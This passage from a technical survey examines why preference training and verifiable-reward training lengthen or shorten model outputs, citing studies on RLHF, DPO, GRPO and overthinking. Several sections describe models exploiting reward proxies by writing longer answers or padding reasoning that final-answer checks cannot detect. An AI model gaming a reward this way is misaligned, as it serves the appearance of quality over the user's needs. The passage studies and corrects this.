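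Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to isolate the part of the reward that comes from length. They trained two reward models together on the Helpful and Harmless data and combined their scores, so that one could account for length while the other learned what people wanted. The length model had 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model. It also had a higher learning rate and random noise in its inputs, which made the meaning of the text hard to learn. After training, they discarded the length model and used only the main model as the reward.

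They also ran RLHF with only the length model as the reward. The average output length of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Llama, grew from 513 to 684, almost the same as the 689 reached with an ordinary reward model. With the main model as the reward, the average was 586. These lengths are probably not in tokens, because several averages exceed the 512-token limit on outputs in training.

Shen and colleagues also show that a correlation across prompts can be misleading. On the evaluation data, their ordinary reward model for Alpaca had a correlation of 0.18 with length, while the one for another model, BLOOMZ, had a correlation of 0.39. Yet RLHF lengthened Alpaca's outputs by 176 and BLOOMZ's by only 11.

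### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues grouped outputs by length into 20-token bins and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The average difference across all outputs estimates how much the reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same. The rest of the gain, which was 98% on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD, is attributed to length. Length's share may be smaller on Stack because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

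The WebGPT estimate is unreliable because few bins contained outputs from both the starting model and the trained one. A second run tripled the KL penalty, which kept the average output at 120 tokens and made the comparison fairer. The gain in reward was much smaller in that run, and length accounted for 85% of it. The shares for Stack and RLCD were 44% and 81%.

This method counts any increase in reward that comes with a longer answer as an effect of length, even if the answer scored higher because it contained another relevant fact. The result shows that RLHF raised the reward mainly by producing longer answers, but it doesn't show whether the extra text was useful.

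Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with one based only on length,

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{T} - 1\right|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at the target and falls off on both sides. AI judges designed to imitate human raters then compared each model's answers with those of the starting model.

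| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| RLHF, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward came within two percentage points of the learned reward in every setting. That is a poor result for the learned reward models, which were trained on thousands of preference pairs.

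Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length reward and a KL penalty wrote answers only 18 tokens longer than the starting model's and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. RLCD shows the same pattern. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If they are right, a reward for length can teach a model to include more detail, even though the reward does not measure detail.

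### Which countermeasures worked

Changes to the reinforcement-learning stage reduced the drift but never eliminated it. Reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from the reward and divides by a running standard deviation, worked best. On WebGPT, it cut the average answer length from 230 tokens to 128, and judges rated the answers about as highly as those from standard RLHF, with a win rate of 49%. On Stack and RLCD, the answers were also shorter but lost significantly more often than they won, with win rates of 46% and 41%.

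The stronger KL penalty lowered the win rate to between 43% and 45% in all three settings, and on RLCD the answers were slightly longer than with the usual penalty. Two methods that targeted length more directly often stopped the reward from rising. A length penalty worked only on RLCD, where it cut the average length from 94 tokens to 72, and omitting long outputs from training worked only on WebGPT.

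Changing the preference data had more varied effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was shorter by any given amount as often as it was longer by that amount. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and won 57% of comparisons with standard RLHF.

Balancing the WebGPT data so that it no longer favoured longer answers left a reward model that predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and RLHF with that model failed. Balancing the RLCD data reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the reward model must have learned to favour length from something other than a simple imbalance.

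Another method added training pairs in which a relevant answer, even one that people had rejected, is preferred to an answer to a different question. This lowered the correlation in every setting without reducing the reward model's accuracy. WebGPT answers shortened to 139 tokens, but RLCD answers lengthened from 94 to 112. The correlation is measured on responses from the starting model, so it may poorly predict answer length after training has changed the model substantially.

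Shen and colleagues' method removed more than half of Alpaca's increase in answer length. In a small human evaluation, its answers scored 57% against those from ordinary RLHF, counting ties as half a win. GPT-4 gave a similar score of 60%.

### The same drift under DPO

DPO can also lengthen answers, even though it learns from a fixed set of answers and never uses a reward model to score new ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens in the dialogues and 37.9 in the summaries, only 3.9 and 2.7 more than rejected ones. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and the histograms show many lengths well outside the range of the data. Drift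 was larger with a smaller $\beta$, which means a weaker KL penalty.

Most of the lengthening happened early. In one dialogue run, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate judged by GPT-4 peaked around then, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the formula for preferences gives the usual DPO loss with one extra term. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

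$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\left(|y_w|-|y_l|\right).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the last term equals 1. That term alone predicts the preference with a probability of 73%, so the pair changes the model less. A pair whose preferred answer is shorter changes it more.

With this term, answer lengths stayed close to those of the starting model. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, though neither change was statistically significant. The advantage was clearer between models with the same average answer length. Models trained with a weak KL penalty and the length term had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models with a strong KL penalty.

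Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested the same method with the same base model and dialogue data and found that it shortened answers only from 250 tokens to 246. The strength of the penalty may explain the smaller effect, but the result suggests that the method needs careful tuning.

### Why the DPO loss depends on length

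The log-ratios in the DPO loss cover whole answers, so each is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)},$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. A longer answer contributes more terms. Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The sums are 3 and 1, so the preferred answer appears to be ahead by 2 nats, although the model has changed equally on every token. If the preferred answer is the short one, it appears to be behind by 2.

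Lu and colleagues argue that this overstates the reward when the preferred answer is longer, so these pairs contribute more to training and the model becomes wordier. But their gradient formula multiplies each pair's update by $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks as $\Delta$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight in the example is $0.45\beta$ when the preferred answer is long and $0.55\beta$ when it is short, so overstating the reward slightly weakens the update.

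The rest of the update may explain more of the increase in length, because it sums over tokens. A 300-token answer contains 299 points at which the text continued and one at which it stopped. Raising the probability of that answer while lowering the probability of a 100-token one therefore pushes the model towards continuing, and preferring the shorter answer pushes it towards stopping. On this view, the sum magnifies length differences in both directions, and outputs get longer because the preferred answer in the data is slightly more often the longer one.

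Lu and colleagues' most direct test fits this explanation. They trained Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned open model, on pairs in which the preferred answer was always longer, and separately on pairs in which it was always shorter. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after the first training and 40.6 after the second. Its score for following precise instructions fell to 6.0 after the second.

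Their remedy, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. In the example, it would use 100 of the 300 tokens in the preferred answer, so both sums would be 1 and the false lead would disappear. SamPO raised the average score on the second set from 40.6 to 49.7. The loss had therefore caused most of the damage, though benchmark scores don't measure answer length.

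SamPO's effect on length was inconsistent. Ordinary DPO raised Tulu's average answer from 262 tokens to 372, while SamPO raised it to 339, less than a third of the increase removed. On the dialogue data, answers averaged 113 tokens with SamPO and 250 with DPO. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens against 54. Summing over tokens is probably one of several causes of DPO's length drift. Gui and colleagues identified another in their BoNBoN experiments, where probability taken away from both answers in a pair tended to go to very long responses.

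Park and colleagues concluded instead that DPO exploits a length bias that appears only outside its training data, much as RLHF exploits a separate reward model. They compared answer length with the DPO model's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio. They found little or no relationship on the preference data, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers the trained models had written.

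Some of the relationship between length and implicit reward is probably arithmetic. The implicit reward is proportional to the sum of the log-ratios between the model and its reference at each token. When the model writes the answer itself, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards whenever the model differs from its reference, whatever caused the difference.

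### How large the drift is as a distance

None of these studies reports a distance between length distributions, but the change in average length gives a lower bound on W1.

| Study | Average before | Average after | W1 is at least | Length data in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 | 130 | means and histograms |
| Singhal and colleagues, Stack | 203 tokens | 257 | 54 | means and histograms |
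| Singhal and colleagues, RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 | 35 | means and histograms |
| Shen and colleagues, Alpaca | 513 (unit not given) | 689 | 176 | means |
| Park and colleagues, dialogue | about 80 tokens | about 160 | about 80 | histograms with means marked |
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu 2 with DPO | 262 tokens | 372 | 110 | means |

The row for Park and colleagues uses the preference data as the reference, and its figure after training comes from their description of answers twice as long. The other rows use the model before preference training as the reference. Singhal and colleagues note that the lengths before and after RLHF barely overlapped on WebGPT and Stack, which implies that total variation was high in both settings.

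### AI judges and length-controlled win rates

Most of the evidence on quality so far comes from AI judges, and a judge that favours long answers would make lengthening look like improvement. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Wang and others, who had GPT-4 compare models of 13 billion parameters with an older OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. But better models may also write fuller answers, and a correlation across models can't separate that effect from a judge's preference for length.

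Judges don't always prefer longer answers. In Lu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 250-token answers to the starting model's answers 74% of the time. Combining DPO with ordinary fine-tuning produced 41-token answers, which GPT-4 preferred 86% of the time.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, has a length-controlled version by Dubois and colleagues (2024). A statistical model predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is its prediction for answers of equal length. Lu and colleagues report both versions:

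| Model | Tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, before | 262 | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| with DPO | 372 | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| with DPO and a length term | 250 | 7.5% | 13.4% |
| with SamPO | 339 | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, before | 421 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| with DPO | 422 | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| with DPO and a length term | 377 | 24.0% | 27.4% |
| with SamPO | 375 | 29.0% | 32.0% |

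DPO improved Tulu's win rate by 5.6 percentage points before adjusting for length and 5.0 points after, so a preference for longer answers explains little of the gain. The length term kept Tulu's answers short but lowered its length-controlled win rate compared with ordinary DPO. For Llama 3, the same term raised the length-controlled win rate by about four points. Ordinary DPO barely changed the length of Llama 3's answers, perhaps because its developers had already used preference training on it.

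A length-controlled win rate removes any advantage correlated with length, including the advantage of real extra detail. It estimates which model would win if their answers were equally long. This is useful for a leaderboard, but it doesn't measure whether the longer answers were worth reading.

The adjustment is also the same for all prompts, and *One Bias After Another* shows how this kind of correction can fail. An existing method for correcting reward models also fits one relationship between length and reward for all prompts. When responses to different prompts were pooled, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, so the correction did not reduce the bias that affects best-of-n.

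### Current reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some may have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another*, first released in March 2026, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging about 171 and 184 words. It then rewrote the correct answer in a wordier form, averaging 477 words. The test measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

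| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually gave the correct answer the higher score when that answer was long. The four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B gave the correct answer the higher score 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

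This test compared concise and verbose answers with the same incorrect answers, not with each other. The difference in results implies that the newer models usually gave the verbose versions lower scores. Length may not be the only reason, because a small model asked to pad its own solution can also introduce mistakes or clumsy explanations.

Among responses to the same prompt, reward correlates only weakly with length. For 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions, the correlations ranged from −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B to 0.17 for DeBERTa, with Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.13. These are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, although the prompts and the models writing the responses were different.

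Correlations within prompts also lower the previous section's best-of-8 estimate, which used pooled correlations for AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B. With the within-prompt correlations and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, best-of-8 would shorten answers by about 9 tokens with the AllenAI model and lengthen them by about 19 with the Skywork model. Yin and colleagues' data also imply only modest lengthening from selection with the same Skywork model.

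These results are correlations and choices between existing answers, so they don't show how long a model's outputs become after a full round of training. A weak correlation at the start of training is encouraging, but RLHF can lead a model to produce responses very different from the ones used to measure that correlation.

### Is the extra length a fault or useful detail?

Researchers disagree about whether a reward for length is a mistake. Some treat length as a shortcut that reward models learn because it is easy. Others hold that longer answers often contain more of what people want, so removing the effect of length also removes useful information. *One Bias After Another* cites work supporting the second view by Hu and colleagues (2025), who separate how desirable a response is from how much information it contains. It also cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that existing corrections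 often go too far and harm performance.

The best evidence that much of the extra length is unnecessary comes from cases where shorter answers were also better. The model that Singhal and colleagues trained on balanced Stack data wrote 109 fewer tokens than the standard one and won more comparisons. Human raters in the study by Shen and colleagues also preferred the shorter answers. The same group trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with and without a KL penalty. The summaries had an average length of 51 with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones in 58% of comparisons. Removing the penalty can damage a model in other ways, so length may not fully explain that preference.

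Preference training can also make answers too short to be useful. In Lu and colleagues' tests, SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, reduced dialogue answers to about 15 tokens. In one example, the preferred answer in the data offered to give the user some links, while the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO's answers still beat the starting model's 79% of the time, so answers can lose useful content and still have a high win rate.

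The failure of balancing on WebGPT is harder to interpret. Without length, the reward model could barely predict which answers people preferred. Perhaps it had only ever learned to use length, or perhaps the longer answers really were more informative and balancing the data hid this. Balancing also discarded training pairs, which would have hurt the reward model in either case.

Both sides can be right about different amounts of length. A person may have a good reason to pick a slightly longer answer, since it may explain more. Exaggerating that preference is easier to fault than the preference itself. It does not justify doubling the length of every answer, and in Park and colleagues' dialogue run, most of the benefit came before most of the training had taken place.

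Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can lengthen a solution without changing whether it is correct. Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer to check against, so the most direct substitute would be to delete the sentences that training added and ask people whether the answer is worse without them.

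## Why does reasoning get longer when models are trained on checkable answers?

Training on checkable answers can make a model's written reasoning several times longer, even when the reward depends only on the final answer and its format. Extra steps help with some hard problems, so training makes those steps more common. Several widely used training algorithms also penalise long wrong answers too lightly. Some of the added text contributes nothing to the answer.

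### Reasoning length and answer length

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer against a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, which had learned only to continue text. In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, separate from its answer.

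The tags let researchers measure reasoning length and answer length separately, and only one of them may drift. For example, if the reasoning grows from 300 tokens to 3,000 and the answer stays at 50, the total output grows from 350 tokens to 3,050. A user who sees only the answer would notice no change in length.

The accuracy reward depends only on the model's final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey that checking the final answer cannot distinguish careful reasoning from a guess with invented steps. Unnecessary reasoning therefore doesn't reduce the reward unless it runs into the token limit.

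### The growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of length growth under RLVR. Its average response length rose steadily over 10,400 training steps, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek-AI interpreted the growth as the model learning to solve problems with more thinking time.

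A change in the token limit complicates this interpretation. The limit rose from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped when it changed. The jump is partly a measurement effect, because the old limit had cut off longer outputs, and partly a training effect, because the model could now earn rewards for solutions it previously could not have finished.

In other projects, response lengths settled well below the limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, reports averages of about 9,000 tokens under a 24,000-token limit and about 5,000 under a 16,000-token limit. Early in training, base models often fail to end their responses, so *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tracks both the share of responses that were cut off and the average length of those that ended normally.

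*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. It measured average response length in characters, leaving out responses that hit the length limit.

| Response | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 |

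Both correct and incorrect responses became about eight times as long. W1 between the earlier and later correct responses is therefore at least 4,344 characters.

### How dividing by length favours long errors

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that part of this kind of growth comes from the GRPO objective. Leaving out the clipping that limits large updates, the version they analyse is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} q_{i,t},$$

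where $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt, $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage, the reward standardised within the group. The ratio $q_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $t$, divided by the probability under the model that generated the response. Each token in a response therefore has a weight of $A_i/L_i$.

Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong responses, so each wrong response has an advantage of −1. If the wrong responses are 100 and 1,000 tokens long, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the short one and 0.001 for the long one. Training discourages the short error more strongly, so long errors become more common relative to short ones. Among correct responses, training encourages the short ones more strongly.

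In a simple model that stops after each token with constant probability $p$, the effect of penalising a response depends on its length. The log-probability of a response with $L$ tokens is $(L-1)\log(1-p)+\log p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is proportional to $1-pL$. Penalising a response shorter than the average of $1/p$ tokens therefore lowers $p$ and lengthens future responses, while penalising a longer one raises $p$ and shortens them.

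If the average is 550 tokens, $1-pL$ is 0.82 for the 100-token error and −0.82 for the 1,000-token error, so their effects on $p$ cancel without dividing by length. Dividing by length changes the values to 0.0082 and −0.00082, which makes the push towards longer outputs ten times as strong as the push towards shorter ones.

Correct responses can offset this bias, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If the two correct responses were also 100 and 1,000 tokens long, they would raise $p$ by as much as the wrong ones lowered it. The bias remains only if the model can learn different stopping probabilities for good and bad attempts, for example by continuing when its reasoning looks wrong. It should therefore mainly make wrong responses longer.

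Training follows the slope of the objective, and in the example, dividing by length changes that slope. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer response also has more terms in its sum, which offsets the division. This is correct for the objective's value, since at the start of an update each response contributes $A_i/G$ regardless of length, but the slope still changes.

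An alternative explanation is that when a response is wrong, lowering the probability of its end-of-text token reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. But this accounts only for the last token. A wrong 1,000-token response also contains 999 choices to continue, and penalising those pushes the model towards stopping earlier.

### Tests of the correction

To remove the bias, Liu, Chen and colleagues divided by a constant instead of by response length. They also stopped dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. They called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") and used both it and ordinary GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems.

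Responses grew along with the reward under both methods. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were substantially shorter than ordinary GRPO's, with no loss of reasoning performance. The paper plots these lengths as curves and does not list the averages.

The result supports the explanation, but the experiment changed two parts of the objective at once. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Removing that division changes which questions influence training most, which could also affect length.

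*R²PO* (2026) reports average response lengths on 100 school mathematics problems early in GRPO training. After 100 steps, correct responses averaged 212.0 tokens, compared with 211.6 for the base model, while incorrect ones had grown from 281.2 to 295.3. This is the expected pattern, but incorrect responses grew by only 5%, and there may have been few of them among the 100 problems. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one fine-tuned only on correct responses.

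The same division can shorten outputs under a different algorithm. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with a related method, GSPO, keeping everything else the same. The model's responses got longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. GSPO discards whole responses whose probability has changed too much, and in practice it discards more wrong responses than correct ones. The update then comes mostly from correct responses, and among these the division favours short ones.

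When Liu, Yin and colleagues cancelled the division in GSPO by multiplying each response's loss by its length, outputs got longer and scores improved:

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, corrected | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

They consider the bias minor in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance, as in the constant-stopping example. GRPO's objective can make wrong responses longer, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that all reasoning gets longer.

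### Useful steps and padding

Dividing by length favours short correct responses, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's correct responses became eight times as long, so the growth in its response length needs another explanation. Its incorrect responses did not lengthen any faster than its correct ones. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* also treats each response as a whole and does not divide by length, so it is unclear whether the training run had this bias.

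Changes in which problems the model solved cannot explain the growth either. None of the three groups of base-model responses averaged more than 1,039 characters. Even if all of those responses had become correct without changing length, the average for correct responses could not have reached 4,965 characters.

The simplest remaining explanation is that longer reasoning solved more problems. Two other results fit it. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO shortened responses when they trained on general science questions, but lengthened them when they added competition mathematics. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning the mathematics required. *Rank-R1* (2025) reports that models trained to rank search results earned steadily higher rewards, but their responses did not get noticeably longer. The paper suggests the task was too simple to need long reasoning, and the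 starting models could already reason adequately.

The choice of training problems can amplify this effect. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) points out that RLVR projects often remove problems that the model nearly always solves. The remaining problems usually need longer solutions, so the model gets little training in stopping early. The paper adds that extra tokens can increase a model's confidence in its final answer and don't lower the reward when it has no length penalty.

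Weak KL control may also have let reasoning grow longer. DeepSeek-AI notes that PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty at each token, which may indirectly penalize length, whereas GRPO puts the KL term in the loss. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set the KL coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps.

Reasoning can also grow when it has no chance of helping. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four problems that it had never solved despite extensive sampling. Every response earned −0.5, yet responses got longer. In the usual form of PPO, the influence of the final reward shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ with each token back from the end. Adding up these influences gives about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so averaging over a response of $T$ tokens gives a loss of roughly

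$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the value that a second network predicted just before the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R = -0.5$, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one.

Fatemi and colleagues present the correlation between falling loss and rising length as direct evidence that minimising the loss made responses longer. This is weak evidence, because the formula gives any longer incorrect response a smaller loss. The growth in length on unsolved problems is more persuasive, though the experiment covers only one small model and four problems. GRPO would not behave the same way, because all advantages are zero when every response in a group gets the same reward.

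A model can also pad its reasoning if longer responses earn more reward. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes trying to improve reasoning by rewarding length directly. Responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

More visible checking is also poor evidence that the added text is useful. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" before reinforcement learning. They also sampled 100 responses per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In nearly half the cases, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

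### Splitting drift by correctness and difficulty

Average length can change simply because a model gets more answers right. If $a$ is the share of correct responses, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong ones, the overall average is $a\mu_c+(1-a)\mu_w$. With primes for the values after training, the mean shift is

$$\Delta\mu = a'(\mu_c'-\mu_c) + (1-a')(\mu_w'-\mu_w) + (a'-a)(\mu_c-\mu_w).$$

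The last term is the effect of the change in accuracy. On MATH500, a 500-problem test set, Fatemi and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens when it was correct and 11,519 when it was wrong. It was correct 83% of the time, so the overall average was about 4,890. If accuracy rose to 90% and the averages for correct and wrong answers stayed the same, the overall average would fall to about 4,320 tokens.

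Splitting responses by correctness alone can also mislead. Suppose a model always solves an easy problem in 500 tokens and always fails a hard one after 5,000. After training, it solves the hard problem half the time, still in 5,000 tokens. The average length of a correct response rises from 500 tokens to 2,000, although the model writes as much on each problem as before.

An analyst should compare the lengths of correct and wrong responses to the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) did this for two small reasoning models, drawing ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and keeping the problems that had both correct and wrong responses. The paper plots the distribution of the difference in average length for each problem. Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one.

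Differences in problem difficulty cannot explain those gaps, but the direction of cause is still unclear. Long reasoning may introduce mistakes, or a model that has gone wrong may keep searching for an answer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong responses were longer in all four of its combinations of model and dataset, and it leaves a similar question open. Counting unfinished responses as wrong widens the gap further, because those responses ran until they reached the token limit.

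Some studies publish or collect enough data to examine whole length distributions. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) plots lengths separately for correct and wrong responses on three mathematics benchmarks, and wrong responses tend to be longer on all three. It also roughly measures repetition by counting how often the correct answer appears within a response. Repeated answers become more common as problems get harder, so some repetition may be useful checking. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) uses 100 responses to each of 60 AIME problems, enough to estimate a separate length distribution for each problem.

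### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Across pooled sets of problems, longer responses are often less accurate. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 responses by Nemotron-4B to AIME 2024 and found that accuracy fell steadily with length. It concludes that the extra computation was largely unproductive, but hard problems could produce the same pattern. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a similar decline for a 32-billion-parameter model and more cautiously linked it to difficulty and uncertainty.

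The same pattern appears in medicine, though with less data. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for correct ones. Judging from the reported test statistics, there were probably fewer than ten wrong answers. The paper proposes treating reasoning longer than 5,000 characters as a warning sign, but so few errors cannot support a precise cut-off.

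*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing each response's length with the average and spread of lengths among correct responses to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that were easy for the model or that it almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest for responses near or slightly below the average length, and lower for those much shorter or longer.

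Experiments that set the reasoning budget give better evidence of cause. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge answers with budgets of 10 or 8,192 tokens. With the larger budget, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where it tended to follow the student's argument. On a test of what pronouns refer to, the larger budget raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

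Additional reasoning can also have no effect. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models could infer what people believe and intend. It found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on one of its simpler benchmarks, and that long reasoning did harm only on highly complex tasks.

Researchers disagree about why accuracy eventually falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one theory, that each step adds a chance of error. It also describes related work which found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper itself attributes the errors to limits on how much earlier text a model can attend to. It also cites evidence of "underthinking", in which models abandon promising approaches too early. In that work, wrong responses were longer because the models kept switching approaches.

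Cutting a response short is the most direct way to find out how much of its reasoning was useful. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures answer accuracy at successive points in the same reasoning and finds the first point where accuracy is highest. It counts the tokens after that point as excess and any later fall in accuracy as harm. Because the method picks the best of several noisy measurements, it will tend to exaggerate the harm unless researchers sample many answers at each point. Researchers could estimate how much of the growth in reasoning length was padding by applying the method before and after training.

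## What makes outputs drift shorter?

Outputs get shorter when a developer fine-tunes a model on short answers, penalises long ones or trains the model to refuse some requests. They also get shorter when a model starts ending its answers too early. The average can fall by the same amount in each case, but different parts of the length distribution move.

Suppose, for example, that responses of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens are equally likely, as in the earlier reference distribution, and that each cause lowers the average by 30 tokens.

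| Cause | Lengths afterwards | Shortest fifth | Median | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on short answers | 70, 120, 170, 220, 270 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Length penalty | 100, 150, 200, 200, 200 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Refusal | 50, 100, 150, 250, 300 | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Early stopping | 100, 100, 150, 200, 300 | 0 | −50 | 0 |

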